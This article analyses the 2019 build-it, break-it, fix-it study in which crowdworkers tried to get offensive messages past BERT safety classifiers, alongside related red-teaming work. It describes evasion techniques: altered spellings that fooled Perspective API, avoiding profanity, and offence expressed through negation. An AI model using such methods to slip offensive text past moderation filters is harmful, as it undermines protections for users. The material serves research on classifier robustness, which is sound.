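# Build-it, break-it, fix-it rounds for training offensive language classifiers in dialogue

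## Offensive language classifiers in 2019 and the idea of build, break and fix

An offensive language classifier is a program that labels a piece of text as offensive or safe. Websites use these classifiers to screen comments, and can hide a flagged comment, hold it for a human moderator, or warn the writer before it appears. In a chatbot, a classifier can check both the user's messages and the bot's replies, since either may be offensive. Amazon's team ran offensive speech detection for the Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational bots that the company announced in 2016. *Conversational AI* (2018) lists filtering profanity, hate speech and inappropriate jokes among the main challenges of building such bots.

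Most of these classifiers learn from labelled examples and do well on new text that resembles them, which gives people who want to offend a reason to write differently. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tried to use that behaviour to improve a classifier. They asked crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, to write offensive messages that the classifier wrongly passed as safe. They retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the cycle, for three rounds on single messages and one on replies within a conversation. A message counted as offensive if the worker thought it unacceptable in "a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".

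### Reasons to expect attack

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. In his apology, Microsoft vice president Peter Lee wrote that the company had built in filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. He blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who had found a vulnerability. Lee was defending the company, but he was also admitting that hostile users had found within a day a weakness its tests had missed. Tay failed in the text it produced, however, so the case is little evidence of how a classifier performs under attack.

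Perspective, a service from Google and its offshoot Jigsaw, scores how "toxic" a comment is on a scale from 0 to 100%. Its developers took millions of comments from publishers and had panels of ten people rate them, and *The New York Times* planned to use the scores as a first pass for its moderators. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration page and altered the offending words by putting a dot between two letters, doubling or swapping letters, or spacing the word out. The scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. One sentence beginning "They're stupid" went from 86% to 2% when the word became "st.upid", which a human reader would still understand. The researchers had no access to the model or its training data, so they tried alterations and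 checked the score after each one. An alteration that worked in one phrase also tended to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of them.

The same phrases also produced false alarms when "not" was inserted. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, and all nine negated phrases scored between 65% and 84%. Nine hand-picked phrases tested on one day in February 2017 are a small sample and don't give an error rate for the whole service, but they suggest that the score depended more on particular words than on the meaning of the sentence. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces another kind of false alarm to a similar cause. Most training comments that contained terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, mostly correctly, and the model learned to associate the terms themselves with toxicity.

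Hosseini and colleagues considered several defences, including a spell checker, a temporary block on users who keep failing the filter, and adversarial training, in which the model is trained to give altered messages the same label as the originals. They doubted that anyone could train on every variant of every word. That doubt is fair for misspellings, which a program can generate endlessly. It leaves open how well adversarial training works when people write the variants, and when they disguise the offence through the meaning of a sentence, which a spell checker can't correct.

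In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested Perspective on a new set of adversarial examples after a major update and still found "troubling shortcomings". Jigsaw is now closing the service, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day.

### Wikipedia comments and chats between strangers

Dinan and colleagues trained the starting classifier, which their workers would try to break, on the Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a public collection of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The collection grew out of work by Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016). *Ex Machina* describes how they had crowdworkers label 115,737 comments for personal attacks, with at least ten people judging each comment. Agreement between the judges was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement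 and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues reported that this was in line with similar studies. People differ over what counts as an attack, and a classifier trained on their labels reflects that disagreement.

Attacks are also rare. In a random sample of comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% were attacks, too few to train on. So they added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, of which 16.9% were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set.

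The 2019 experiments used a later version of the data, from a public contest on the website Kaggle, with six toxic labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Dinan and colleagues merged all six into "offensive" and called the rest "safe". They trained on 114,656 comments, of which 10.2% were offensive, and set aside 15,958 for tuning and 15,957 for testing. (Their table lists 9.1% of the test set as offensive but 90.1% as safe, so 9.9% is probably the intended figure.) The labels differ from those of the original study, and the shares are not exactly comparable, but the 10% share of offensive comments is roughly ten times that in the random sample from Wikipedia.

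Talk-page comments are not much like chat, so Dinan and colleagues turned to ConvAI2, the dataset of a 2018 chatbot competition. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was made. Pairs of crowdworkers who did not know each other each received a persona of at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children", and chatted in character to get acquainted. The training set holds 17,878 dialogues, which are friendly and rather bland. That suited the 2019 experiments, which used ConvAI2 first for safe messages, each checked by two workers, to set beside the offensive ones, and later for conversations that workers would continue offensively.

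In another stage of the competition, unpaid volunteers talked to the bots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. They behaved differently from the polite, paid strangers the bots had learned from. So many of the volunteers' chats were senseless, offensive or off-task that the organisers discarded the results.

### From a message to a yes or no

Dinan and colleagues tried two classifiers, of which fastText is the simpler. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned beforehand from a large body of Wikipedia text. To classify a message, it averages the vectors of the words, and a final linear layer multiplies the averaged numbers by learned weights and adds them up to produce a verdict. The method is fast and often good enough, but averaging discards word order. "You are not an idiot, he is" and "he is not an idiot, you are" contain the same seven words, so fastText in this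 form gives both the same answer.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes word order into account. It is a transformer, a network that splits a message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, here of 768 numbers. The vectors pass through twelve layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the others, so "killing" can have one vector in a joke and another in a threat. A special marker is added to the front of every message, and its vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the message. A linear layer uses that summary to classify the message as offensive or safe. BERT had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and Dinan and colleagues then trained the whole network further on the Wikipedia comments to produce the starting classifier, A0.

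### What A0's scores mean

Recall is the share of offensive messages that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive. A0 had a recall of 81.53% and a precision of 85.29% on its own Wikipedia test set. If 9.9% of the test comments (about 1,580) are offensive, A0 caught about 1,290 of them, missed about 290, and also flagged about 220 harmless ones. These counts are calculated from the published percentages and are not in the paper.

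Either score is easy to raise at the other's expense, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 85.29 \times 81.53}{85.29 + 81.53} \approx 83.37$$

This is the F1 of the offensive class. One can compute an F1 for the safe class in the same way, and weighted F1 is the average of the two, weighted by each class's share of the data. A0's weighted F1 is 96.73. The safe class largely determines this score, because safe comments make up nine tenths of the test set. They are also easy to classify correctly, and A0's F1 on them must be about 98.2, calculated from its other two scores. A classifier that called every comment safe would catch no offensive comments and still reach a weighted F1 of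 about 85 (again a calculation, not a published result). Dinan and colleagues therefore preferred the F1 of the offensive class, but reported both.

| Classifier | F1, offensive class | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| A0 (BERT) | 83.4 | 96.7 |
| Recurrent network of Khatri and colleagues (2018) | not given | 95.4 |

A0 beats fastText by 12 points on the offensive class but by less than 2 on weighted F1. By either measure, A0 was a strong classifier for its time and outperformed the earlier network that Khatri and colleagues had tested on similarly divided data.

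Precision also depends on how common offence is. If A0 were run on comments of which only 0.9% were attacks, as in the random Wikipedia sample, and its error rates on offensive and safe text stayed the same, its precision would drop from 85% to roughly a third, because there would be many more harmless comments to flag wrongly for each real attack. So even before anyone tries to fool the classifier, its test scores apply only to data with a similar mix of offensive and safe text.

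### Where the cycle came from

The name "build it, break it, fix it" comes from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three programming contests held in 2015 with 116 teams in total. Teams had about two weeks to write a program to a specification, for example a pair of programs that imitate a cash machine and its bank. They then searched one another's code for faults and had to submit a test that exposed each one. The organisers' software ran each test on both a reference program and the program being tested. For an ordinary bug, it accepted the report only if the reference program passed and the other failed. In the spring contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests, and the software rejected 15,314 of them.

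This design contributed a demand for proof and gave breakers a reason to search hard, since a security hole earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug. Fixing had a smaller role. Builders repaired their programs once, by hand, and no one attacked the repaired programs again. The repairs served mainly to determine the score, because several tests fixed by one repair counted as a single fault.

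Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, applied the contest to language processing. They reasoned that users would try to break any released system for fun, and that ordinary test data, drawn from the same source as the training data, would not show where the system was brittle. Research teams built systems, most of them to tell positive from negative film reviews. Other teams took sentences from existing reviews and changed them slightly. For example, "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude system could misclassify because of the word "mad". A pair of original and changed sentences broke a system if the system classified one correctly and the other incorrectly. Each of the six sentiment systems failed on between 24% and 29% of the pairs.

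There was no fixing phase. The breakers could study a sample of the systems' output but could not try their sentences on a live system. The organisers later found some of the breakers' labels questionable. Ruef and colleagues could settle most disputes with a reference program, but only human judgement can settle what mood a sentence expresses or whether it is offensive.

*Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) combined crowdworkers with repeated rounds in a method called Mechanical Turker Descent, named after Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. The team included Jason Weston, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper. In each round, thirty workers taught a virtual dragon to obey typed commands in a text adventure by writing commands and the actions that should follow. The software trained a separate model on each worker's examples plus a shared pool, tested it on the other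 workers' examples, and ranked the workers for a bonus. All the examples then went into the shared pool for the next round. While writing, workers also saw immediately whether the current model already got an example right.

After five rounds the model was right 41.8% of the time, against 33.4% for one trained on examples that cost the same money but came from ordinary paid collection. Part of that gap arose because competing workers wrote about 30% more examples than those limited to ten each. With the limit of ten, the method still reached 40.2%, or 38.6% without live feedback. Showing workers the model's answers therefore added 1.6 points, and most of the advantage came from other parts of the design. The incentives also differ from those in the 2019 study. The dragon's trainers won by teaching the model, so they gained nothing from an example too hard for it to learn from, whereas workers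 who score by fooling a classifier have no reason to care whether it can learn from their messages.

Dinan and colleagues combined these pieces. They gave the breaking to crowdworkers, who could test each message against a live classifier, and they replaced repair by hand with retraining on the messages that got through. They then had crowdworkers attack the retrained classifier, which neither earlier contest had done. They call the procedure fully automated, but this is true only of the organising and the repair, since people still wrote every attack and judged whether it was offensive. Crowdworkers had already served as breakers in *Beat the Machine*, in which Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged them in 2011 to find errors that a model's owners did not know about. The 2019 paper does not cite this work.

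Each round produced a new classifier. In the first round, workers attacked A0, and their successful messages and the Wikipedia comments were used to train A1. In the second round, workers attacked both A0 and A1, which led to A2. The third round led in the same way to A3, the classifier that workers then faced in conversation.

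## How workers attacked the classifier

Dinan and colleagues describe the cycle as a four-step algorithm: build it, break it, fix it and repeat. In the single-turn task, where each message stands on its own, workers trying to fool the classifier got 1,000 offensive messages past it in each round of breaking. Each new classifier was trained on these adversarial messages from every round so far and on the Wikipedia comments.

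In this method, people try to break the classifier. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually have a program search for the alterations, since changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows. But even a small change to a sentence can greatly alter its meaning, and a program that rewrites an insult may not detect that the result is no longer insulting.

### One session

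The task looked like a chat window. A line at the top showed the worker's score and how much of the task was left. Below that were instructions to write a message from scratch that the worker believed was "NOT OK" but that "our system" would mark as "OK". The worker earned a point if the classifier marked the message "OK", and otherwise could try once more for the same point. Each session offered five points, so it took between five and ten messages.

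A message counted as "not OK" if it would not be acceptable to send in a friendly conversation with someone just met online. Dinan and colleagues chose this wording to cover many kinds of unacceptable message without imposing their own definitions, and they specified someone met online to suggest a public forum. Even mild messages can therefore count as offensive, such as teasing that would be fine between friends or a question about a stranger's weight (an invented example), which is neither obscene nor a threat.

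A0, however, was trained on the Wikipedia labels, which cover categories such as threats, obscenity and insults. Some messages may therefore have got past A0 because the two definitions differed, not because A0 failed to detect their meaning. This explanation is weaker from round 2 onwards, because A1 and A2 had trained on messages that workers chose under the new definition.

Half the time, the worker also received a topic to write about. The 1,365 possible topics, which crowdworkers had supplied for ordinary conversation, included commuting, Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The topics were meant to add variety by making it harder to reuse a phrase that had got past the classifier. Otherwise a worker could submit five versions of the same phrase, and 1,000 messages of that kind would be of little use for training the next classifier. Dinan and colleagues did not report whether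 messages written to a topic differed from the rest.

Workers got a second try so that they could get a sense of the classifier's weaknesses. There is some evidence that attackers learn this way. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to provoke chatbots into offensive replies over conversations of 14 messages. The odds that raters later judged a reply offensive rose by about 15% with each further message, and by about 4% with each task the worker had already done (both calculated from the published regression coefficients). Xu and colleagues concluded that workers were finding the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to.

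Part of the rise within a conversation may have occurred simply because the workers' own messages also became more offensive as it went on. The bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of safe ones. In the single-turn task, the classifier judged each message separately, so attackers could improve their results only by learning.

The workers who attacked the offensive language classifier in 2019 learned only whether a message had passed. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave workers more feedback. Their workers read a short passage and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, trying to make a language model choose the wrong category. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model gave to each answer, so they could tell whether a change had brought it closer to a mistake. Workers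 had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and up to ten in later rounds.

The points in the 2019 task carried no pay. Dinan and colleagues used them to make the task feel like a game, and paid bonuses for "good effort" without saying how they judged it. Since points earned no money, workers had no financial motive to claim falsely that they had fooled the classifier, but they also had little reason to keep looking for a clever attack once the easy ones stopped working. In the passage task, the average time per confirmed success rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, and Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder. They also paid a bonus for each success, only after other people had confirmed it.

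### Passing two classifiers at once

From the second round on, a message failed if either A0 or the newest classifier flagged it.

| Round | Classifiers that had to mark the message as safe | Messages that only A0 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 | does not apply |
| 2 | A0 and A1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | A0 and A2 | 0.8% |
| In conversation | A0 and A3 | 1.4% |

Dinan and colleagues do not explain why they kept A0 in the test. A likely reason is that retraining can make a classifier worse at what it already does well. If A1 had become worse at spotting plain insults, workers attacking A1 alone could have gone back to using them, and the second round would have collected messages that A0 already caught.

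The extra filter made little difference. A0 stopped about one in fifty of the messages that A1 passed in round 2, and about one in twenty-four of those that A2 passed in round 3 (calculated from the published shares). Dinan and colleagues took these small numbers as a sign that A0 was poor at catching adversarial messages. The numbers would also be small if the retrained classifiers could still catch nearly all the offensive messages workers were now writing that A0 could catch.

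In round 3, an offensive message counted as a success if A0 and A2 both marked it safe, even if A1 would have flagged it. A0 and A2 have an F1 of zero on the round's held-out messages because the round admitted only offensive messages that both had missed. A1 has an F1 of 32.1, so some of the attacks exploited weaknesses that A2 had and A1 did not. Requiring messages to get past every earlier classifier would have kept these attacks out of the data and hidden a fault in A2. Leaving A1 out is defensible because A2 was the newest classifier, the one that a website or chatbot would actually run.

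Each newest classifier was also a single trained network. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes, so workers may have found quirks of one network instead of general weaknesses. Nie and colleagues guarded against this in their second and third rounds by training several versions of the model and picking one at random for each attempt. The type of model that workers had attacked still scored only about 20% on the test examples from those rounds, when guessing would score 33%. Most of the weaknesses were therefore common to that type of model. The task is different, but the result makes it less likely that the 2019 workers were mainly finding quirks of one network.

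### The attacker's word

The interface could check whether the classifier had marked a message as safe, but the procedure relied on the worker who wrote the message to judge whether it was offensive. Dinan and colleagues describe no second reviewer for the offensive messages, although two workers checked each safe one. They write that the examples "were found to be clearly offensive" but don't say who judged them or how.

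A harmless message can count as a successful attack. Suppose a worker writes "I don't really like bowling". The classifier correctly marks it as safe, so the worker gets a point and the message enters the data labeled as offensive. The worker may think the message is rude, may have misread the instructions, or may want to finish quickly, since five bland messages end the session in half the time that ten failed attacks would take. If the message is used for training, it teaches the next classifier to flag harmless text. If it is held out for evaluation, a classifier that correctly marks it as safe is scored as wrong.

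The attack task also concentrates these errors. Let $h$ be the share of submitted messages that are really harmless, $s$ the share of harmless messages that the classifier passes, and $m$ the share of offensive messages that it misses. Then

$$\text{harmless share of the successes} = \frac{h\,s}{h\,s + (1-h)\,m}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the messages workers submit as offensive are harmless ($h$) and that the classifier passes 95% of harmless messages ($s$). If the classifier misses 75% of the offensive messages, about 6% of the apparent successes are harmless. If it improves and misses only 20%, the harmless share rises to 20%, even though the workers are just as careful. A better classifier stops more of the real attacks but still passes the harmless messages, so the later rounds should have the least reliable labels. Ordinary messages, written with no classifier to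 beat, do not go through this selection, so their harmless share would stay at 5%.

The closest thing to a recheck of the real data is an annotation of 100 messages from round 1. People who did not know where the messages came from sorted them by type of offence. The shares for the five types add up to 98%, and a message could belong to more than one type, so at least two messages belonged to none. Those messages may still be offensive, because the list had no category for other kinds of offence. The sample is also small and comes from the round in which, by the reasoning above, the labels should be most accurate.

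On their data release page, Dinan and colleagues describe the messages by round and mention no further check of the labels. A year later, Xu and colleagues, a team that included Dinan and Weston, trained and tested new classifiers on the messages, and they describe no relabelling either.

Both of the later protocols had other people confirm the attacker's label. Nie and colleagues showed each apparent success to two other workers, and to a third if those two disagreed. An example counted only if two of them sided with the writer, and the test sets consist entirely of such examples. The check removed a great deal:

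| Round of the passage task | Examples the model got wrong by the writer's label | Wrong and confirmed by others | Share confirmed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

Other readers did not confirm about half of the apparent successes in the later rounds, and the confirmed share fell as the model improved, as the formula predicts. These shares should not be taken as estimates for the 2019 messages, because judging whether a statement follows from a passage can be subtle, and offence may be easier to recognise. They do show that an attacker's own count of successes can far exceed the number other readers accept.

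Nie and colleagues also found that confirmed examples were much more useful for training than unverified ones, especially in the later rounds. Checking may not explain all of the difference, because other workers checked only examples that the model had answered incorrectly, so the confirmed examples were also harder for the model.

The chatbot study is closer to the 2019 task because it also concerns offence. While talking to the bot, the attacker marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe and, for the unsafe ones, guessed what share of the population would agree: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other people then judged the replies. Attackers seem to have been more likely than these later raters to judge a reply unsafe. At the baseline of the regression by Xu and colleagues, the odds of an "unsafe" verdict were nearly three times as high for the attacker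 as for a later rater. This figure is calculated from the coefficients, which the paper does not print for individual bots, so the gap could differ between bots.

People often disagree about what is offensive even when they have no points to win. In a separate task, at least three workers labelled each message in these conversations by type of offence. Their Krippendorff's alpha on the simpler question of offensive or safe was 0.53, not far above the 0.45 for the judges who labelled the Wikipedia comments. With agreement this low, one person's label is weak evidence of what most people would think.

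Xu and colleagues, who admitted test examples only when several people agreed on them, warn that such a rule can miss offence to minority groups. Reviewers may vote a remark harmless if it insults a small group that none of them belongs to. The 2019 procedure would have kept such a message, because it did not require anyone to agree with the worker who wrote it.

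## How often the attacks succeeded in each round

Most attacks succeeded in the first round and most failed in the third, going by the workers' own judgement of what was offensive. Dinan and colleagues report both the average score per session, out of five points, and the share of individual messages that passed every classifier in use.

| Round | Classifiers in use | Average score out of 5 | Messages that passed | Messages sent per success (calculated) |
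|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | A0 and A1 | 2.56 | 31.1% | 3.2 |
| 3 | A0 and A2 | 1.6 | 18.3% | 5.5 |

If every success went into the data, workers sent about 1,350 messages to produce the 1,000 successful ones in round 1, about 3,200 in round 2 and about 5,500 in round 3 (these figures are also calculated). With this many messages, chance would move the pass rates by only two or three percentage points if the messages were independent. A few prolific workers could move them further, and the paper does not give the number of workers, but a fall from 74% to 18% is far too large to be due to chance.

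### Two tries for each point

Workers won 32% of the points in round 3, although only 18.3% of their messages passed, because they had two tries at each point. Suppose that every message passes with probability $q$, on the first try and the second alike. A worker loses the point only if both tries fail, which happens with probability $(1-q)^2$, so

$$\text{expected score} = 5 \times \left[1 - (1-q)^2\right]$$

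For round 3 this gives $5 \times (1 - 0.817^2) \approx 1.66$, close to the reported 1.6. The predictions for rounds 1 and 2 are 4.67 and 2.63, against reported scores of 4.56 and 2.56. The formula is not in the paper, but it shows that the two measures agree for the single-turn rounds. (It does not fit the later conversational round, where the published pass rate is too high for the published score.)

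All three predictions are slightly too high, probably because the two tries were not equally likely to succeed. If workers used every try they were entitled to, the score and pass rate imply that first tries succeeded about 77%, 35% and 25% of the time in the three rounds, and second tries about 61%, 24% and 9%. The 9% is rough because a small rounding difference in the score would change it noticeably.

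Workers did worse on average on their second try, which is a little surprising because it was supposed to let them use what they had learned from the first. They may well have learned something, but second tries happened only after the first had failed, and so came more often from weaker attackers or involved awkward topics.

The number of tries also affects how strong a classifier looks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against comparing the success rate of a single attempt with the rate of at least one success in many. They criticise a comparison of two chatbot attacks in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

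The same calculation for the 2019 rounds, with equal and independent tries, gives these chances of getting at least one message through:

| Round | One try | Two tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 53% | 98% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 87% |

With ten tries, the progress from A0 to A2 looks modest. The last column probably understates how well the classifiers would do, since second tries succeeded less often than first ones. In the extreme case, where 18% of workers always succeed and the rest never do, extra tries would not raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. For one chatbot, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% across most settings, while the success rate in 49 attempts varied a good deal. An average pass rate therefore isn't enough to determine how well a classifier would hold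 up against someone who keeps trying. Real users can keep trying unless a website stops them, for instance with the temporary block that Hosseini and colleagues considered.

### Which classifier flagged the messages

From the second round on, two classifiers judged every message, and Dinan and colleagues report how often they agreed.

| Verdict | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every classifier in use | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |
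| Only the newest classifier flagged it | does not apply | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| A0 and the newest classifier both flagged it | does not apply | 23.7% | 16.1% |
| Only A0 flagged it | 25.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Adding the rows shows that A0 flagged 25.7%, 24.3% and 16.9% of messages in the three rounds, while A1 flagged 68.4% in round 2 and A2 flagged 81.0% in round 3. If the same messages had not also had to get past A0, the pass rates would have been less than one percentage point higher. Workers might have written different messages, though, if they had faced only the newest classifier.

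A0 is more useful here as a baseline because it stayed the same throughout, so any change in the share of messages it flagged must come from the messages. If workers had lost interest and written cruder attacks in later rounds, A0 should have flagged a larger share. It flagged a smaller one, so declining effort is a poor explanation for the falling scores.

In round 2, A0 let through about 76% of the messages and A1 about 32%. In round 3, A0 let through about 83% and A2 about 19%. Both classifiers in each round were given the same messages, so changes in the workforce cannot explain the gap. A0 missed far more even though its task was no harder. Workers saw a single result from "our system", and the newest classifier was behind almost every rejection, so their second tries were in effect attempts to get around that classifier.

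These comparisons cover only messages that workers meant to be offensive. If a classifier had flagged every message, workers would have scored zero, but the classifier would have been useless in a chatbot. Lower worker scores are an improvement only if false alarms don't rise too much, and the retrained classifiers did produce more false alarms on Wikipedia comments.

### Other explanations for the fall

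Dinan and colleagues take the falling scores as a sign that the task became harder for workers, and conclude from their experiments as a whole that each retraining made the classifier more robust. The size of the fall supports them, especially since workers could change their approach after a failure. But the rounds took place one after another, and they do not report whether the same workers returned, how long workers spent on each message or how experienced they were.

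Nie and colleagues note that a lower error rate in a later round of their passage task means a better model only when "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty", and such comparisons all depend on that condition. The difficulty changed in their third round, when they added news, fiction, speech transcripts and other texts to the Wikipedia passages. The confirmed error rate rose slightly in that round, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, so the harder texts had hidden an improvement in the model.

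A control group would help separate changes in the classifier from changes in the workers. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) included one in a similar passage task. Over 20 rounds, one group of workers attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, while another attacked the original model throughout. Both groups worked at the same time of day, and nobody could join more than one group. The success rate stayed roughly constant against the original model and fell against the retrained one.

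That is good evidence that retraining, rather than a general decline among workers, can produce this kind of fall. The success rate against the unchanged model varied from round to round, which Wallace and colleagues attributed to some workers being better at fooling it than others. Such variation matters more when there are only three rounds. Their model also had an easier task than the offensive language classifier, since all 20 rounds used the same ten paragraphs and the model could learn them.

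In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds of attacks on a hate speech classifier. Their 20 trained annotators wrote both hateful messages and harmless ones that the classifier might wrongly flag. The share of entries the classifier got wrong fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Vidgen and colleagues argue that these figures may understate how much the classifier improved, because the annotators became more skilled over the rounds.

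The instructions also changed between their rounds, so the four figures are not strictly comparable. In round 2 the annotators received a list of known weak points to target, and in round 3 they began to base entries on real hateful content. From round 2 on, half the entries were small alterations of existing ones, and annotators wrote these alterations without seeing the classifier's prediction. Their result has a clear advantage over the 2019 scores because nearly half of the entries were harmless, so a classifier could not have lowered its error rate simply by flagging more.

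### When the attacker decides what counts

The workers' labels are another possible source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues show that mistakes in judging whether attacks succeeded can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

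In the 2019 task, the errors that matter are harmless messages that workers submitted as offensive. Take again the invented case in which 5% of all submitted messages are harmless and the classifiers pass 95% of those. Harmless messages then add almost five points to the pass rate in every round, however good the classifier is. Subtracting them leaves these shares of offensive messages that got through:

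| Round | Reported pass rate | Offensive messages missed, in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 73% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 28% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 14% |

So a steady supply of mislabelled messages would make the improvement look smaller. It would look smaller still if frustrated workers submitted more bland messages as the task got harder.

Mislabelled messages could also make the improvement look larger than it was. Retraining on them might teach a classifier to flag harmless text, which would lower the pass rate without any better detection of offence. In this example, that could account for at most about five points of the fall. A sharp drop in the number of harmless messages after round 1 would have a larger effect, but it could explain the whole fall only if about three quarters of all round 1 messages, and nearly all of the successes, had been harmless. That is not credible, because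 when people sorted 100 of the round 1 successes by type of offence, they labelled 28 as bullying, which was only one of the types.

Mislabelling makes the exact rates uncertain but can't plausibly explain the trend. The trend and the verdicts on identical messages are fairly strong evidence that A1 and A2 were harder to fool than A0. How much harder is less certain, because it depends on the attackers and on how many tries they get.

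### The classifiers that nobody attacked

Dinan and colleagues ran three single-turn rounds of attacks, which tested only two retrained classifiers, A1 and A2. They did not run a fourth round against A3. Workers did attack A3 in conversation, averaging a score of 2.89, but that was a different task that gave them new ways to be offensive.

Extending the trend is not a safe way to fill this gap. The pass rate fell by 43 points after the first retraining and by 13 after the second, so a further fall would probably have been smaller. In the hate speech study, the error rate barely changed between the third and fourth rounds.

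Nobody attacked S1, S2 or S3 either. This omission is more serious, because live attacks on them could have shown how much of the improvement came from using adversarial messages. Some of A0's failures in round 1 may have come only from its different definition of offence, and training on ordinary messages, as with S1, could have removed them. The pass rate against S1 might then also have been well below 74%. Dinan and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier on held-out messages, but those messages came from attacks on A0, A1 and A2, so they weren't written to exploit S1's weaknesses.

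In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the research group Redwood Research ran a test much closer to the one that was missing. They name the 2019 study as their closest precedent. Their classifier had to flag story continuations in which a character gets hurt. After several rounds of retraining, they had contractors attack four versions of it, from the starting classifier to the final one. Each contractor was given a random version each day without being told which, and the contractors spent roughly equal time on each version. Two other people checked every successful attack, and a third broke ties.

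Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took per success. With a tool that suggested changes of wording, the average rose from 13 minutes against the starting classifier to 26 against the final one. In a smaller comparison without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. These times can't be compared with the fourfold rise in messages per success in 2019, because the tasks and starting classifiers were so different. But the design would have suited the 2019 study well. Workers assigned at random to A0, A1, A2, A3 and the three S classifiers could have attacked all seven over the same period, with no classifier backed by A0 as a second barrier.

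## How the language of the attacks became less explicit

The messages that got past the classifiers contained far fewer swear words than ordinary offensive messages. Dinan and colleagues collected the 3,000 ordinary messages using the same instructions, but without the part about fooling a system. They searched both collections for words on a public list of English obscenities and for the word "not".

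| Messages | With a listed obscenity | With "not" | Average characters | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (3,000) | 18.2% | 2.8% | 48.6 | 9.4 |
| Adversarial, round 1 (1,000) | 2.6% | 5.8% | 53.7 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial, round 2 (1,000) | 1.5% | 5.5% | 44.5 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial, round 3 (1,000) | 1.2% | 9.8% | 45.7 | 9.3 |

Most of the drop in profanity came between the ordinary messages and round 1. Ordinary messages were seven times as likely as round 1 messages to contain a listed word, and the low rate in round 1 left little room for further decline. The percentages correspond to 26 messages in round 1, 15 in round 2 and 12 in round 3. The fall from 26 to 12 is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but the fall from 15 to 12 is not.

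The share of messages containing "not" was twice as high in round 1 as in the ordinary messages, stayed level in round 2 and rose again in round 3. Both increases are well beyond sampling error. Workers didn't need longer messages to avoid obscene words. Messages in round 1 were about 10% longer than ordinary messages, but those in rounds 2 and 3 were slightly shorter.

### What readers found in 200 messages

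A word list can't detect metaphors, so Dinan and colleagues also had people read 100 ordinary and 100 adversarial messages from round 1 without knowing which were which. The readers noted features of the language and the kind of offence. The last column below gives each difference in percentage points with a 95% margin of error. The margins are calculated from the published shares and are not in the paper.

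| Feature or kind of offence | Ordinary | Adversarial, round 1 | Difference (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% | −13 ± 7 |
| Other offending words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% | −7 ± 8 |
| Negation | 12% | 23% | +11 ± 10 |
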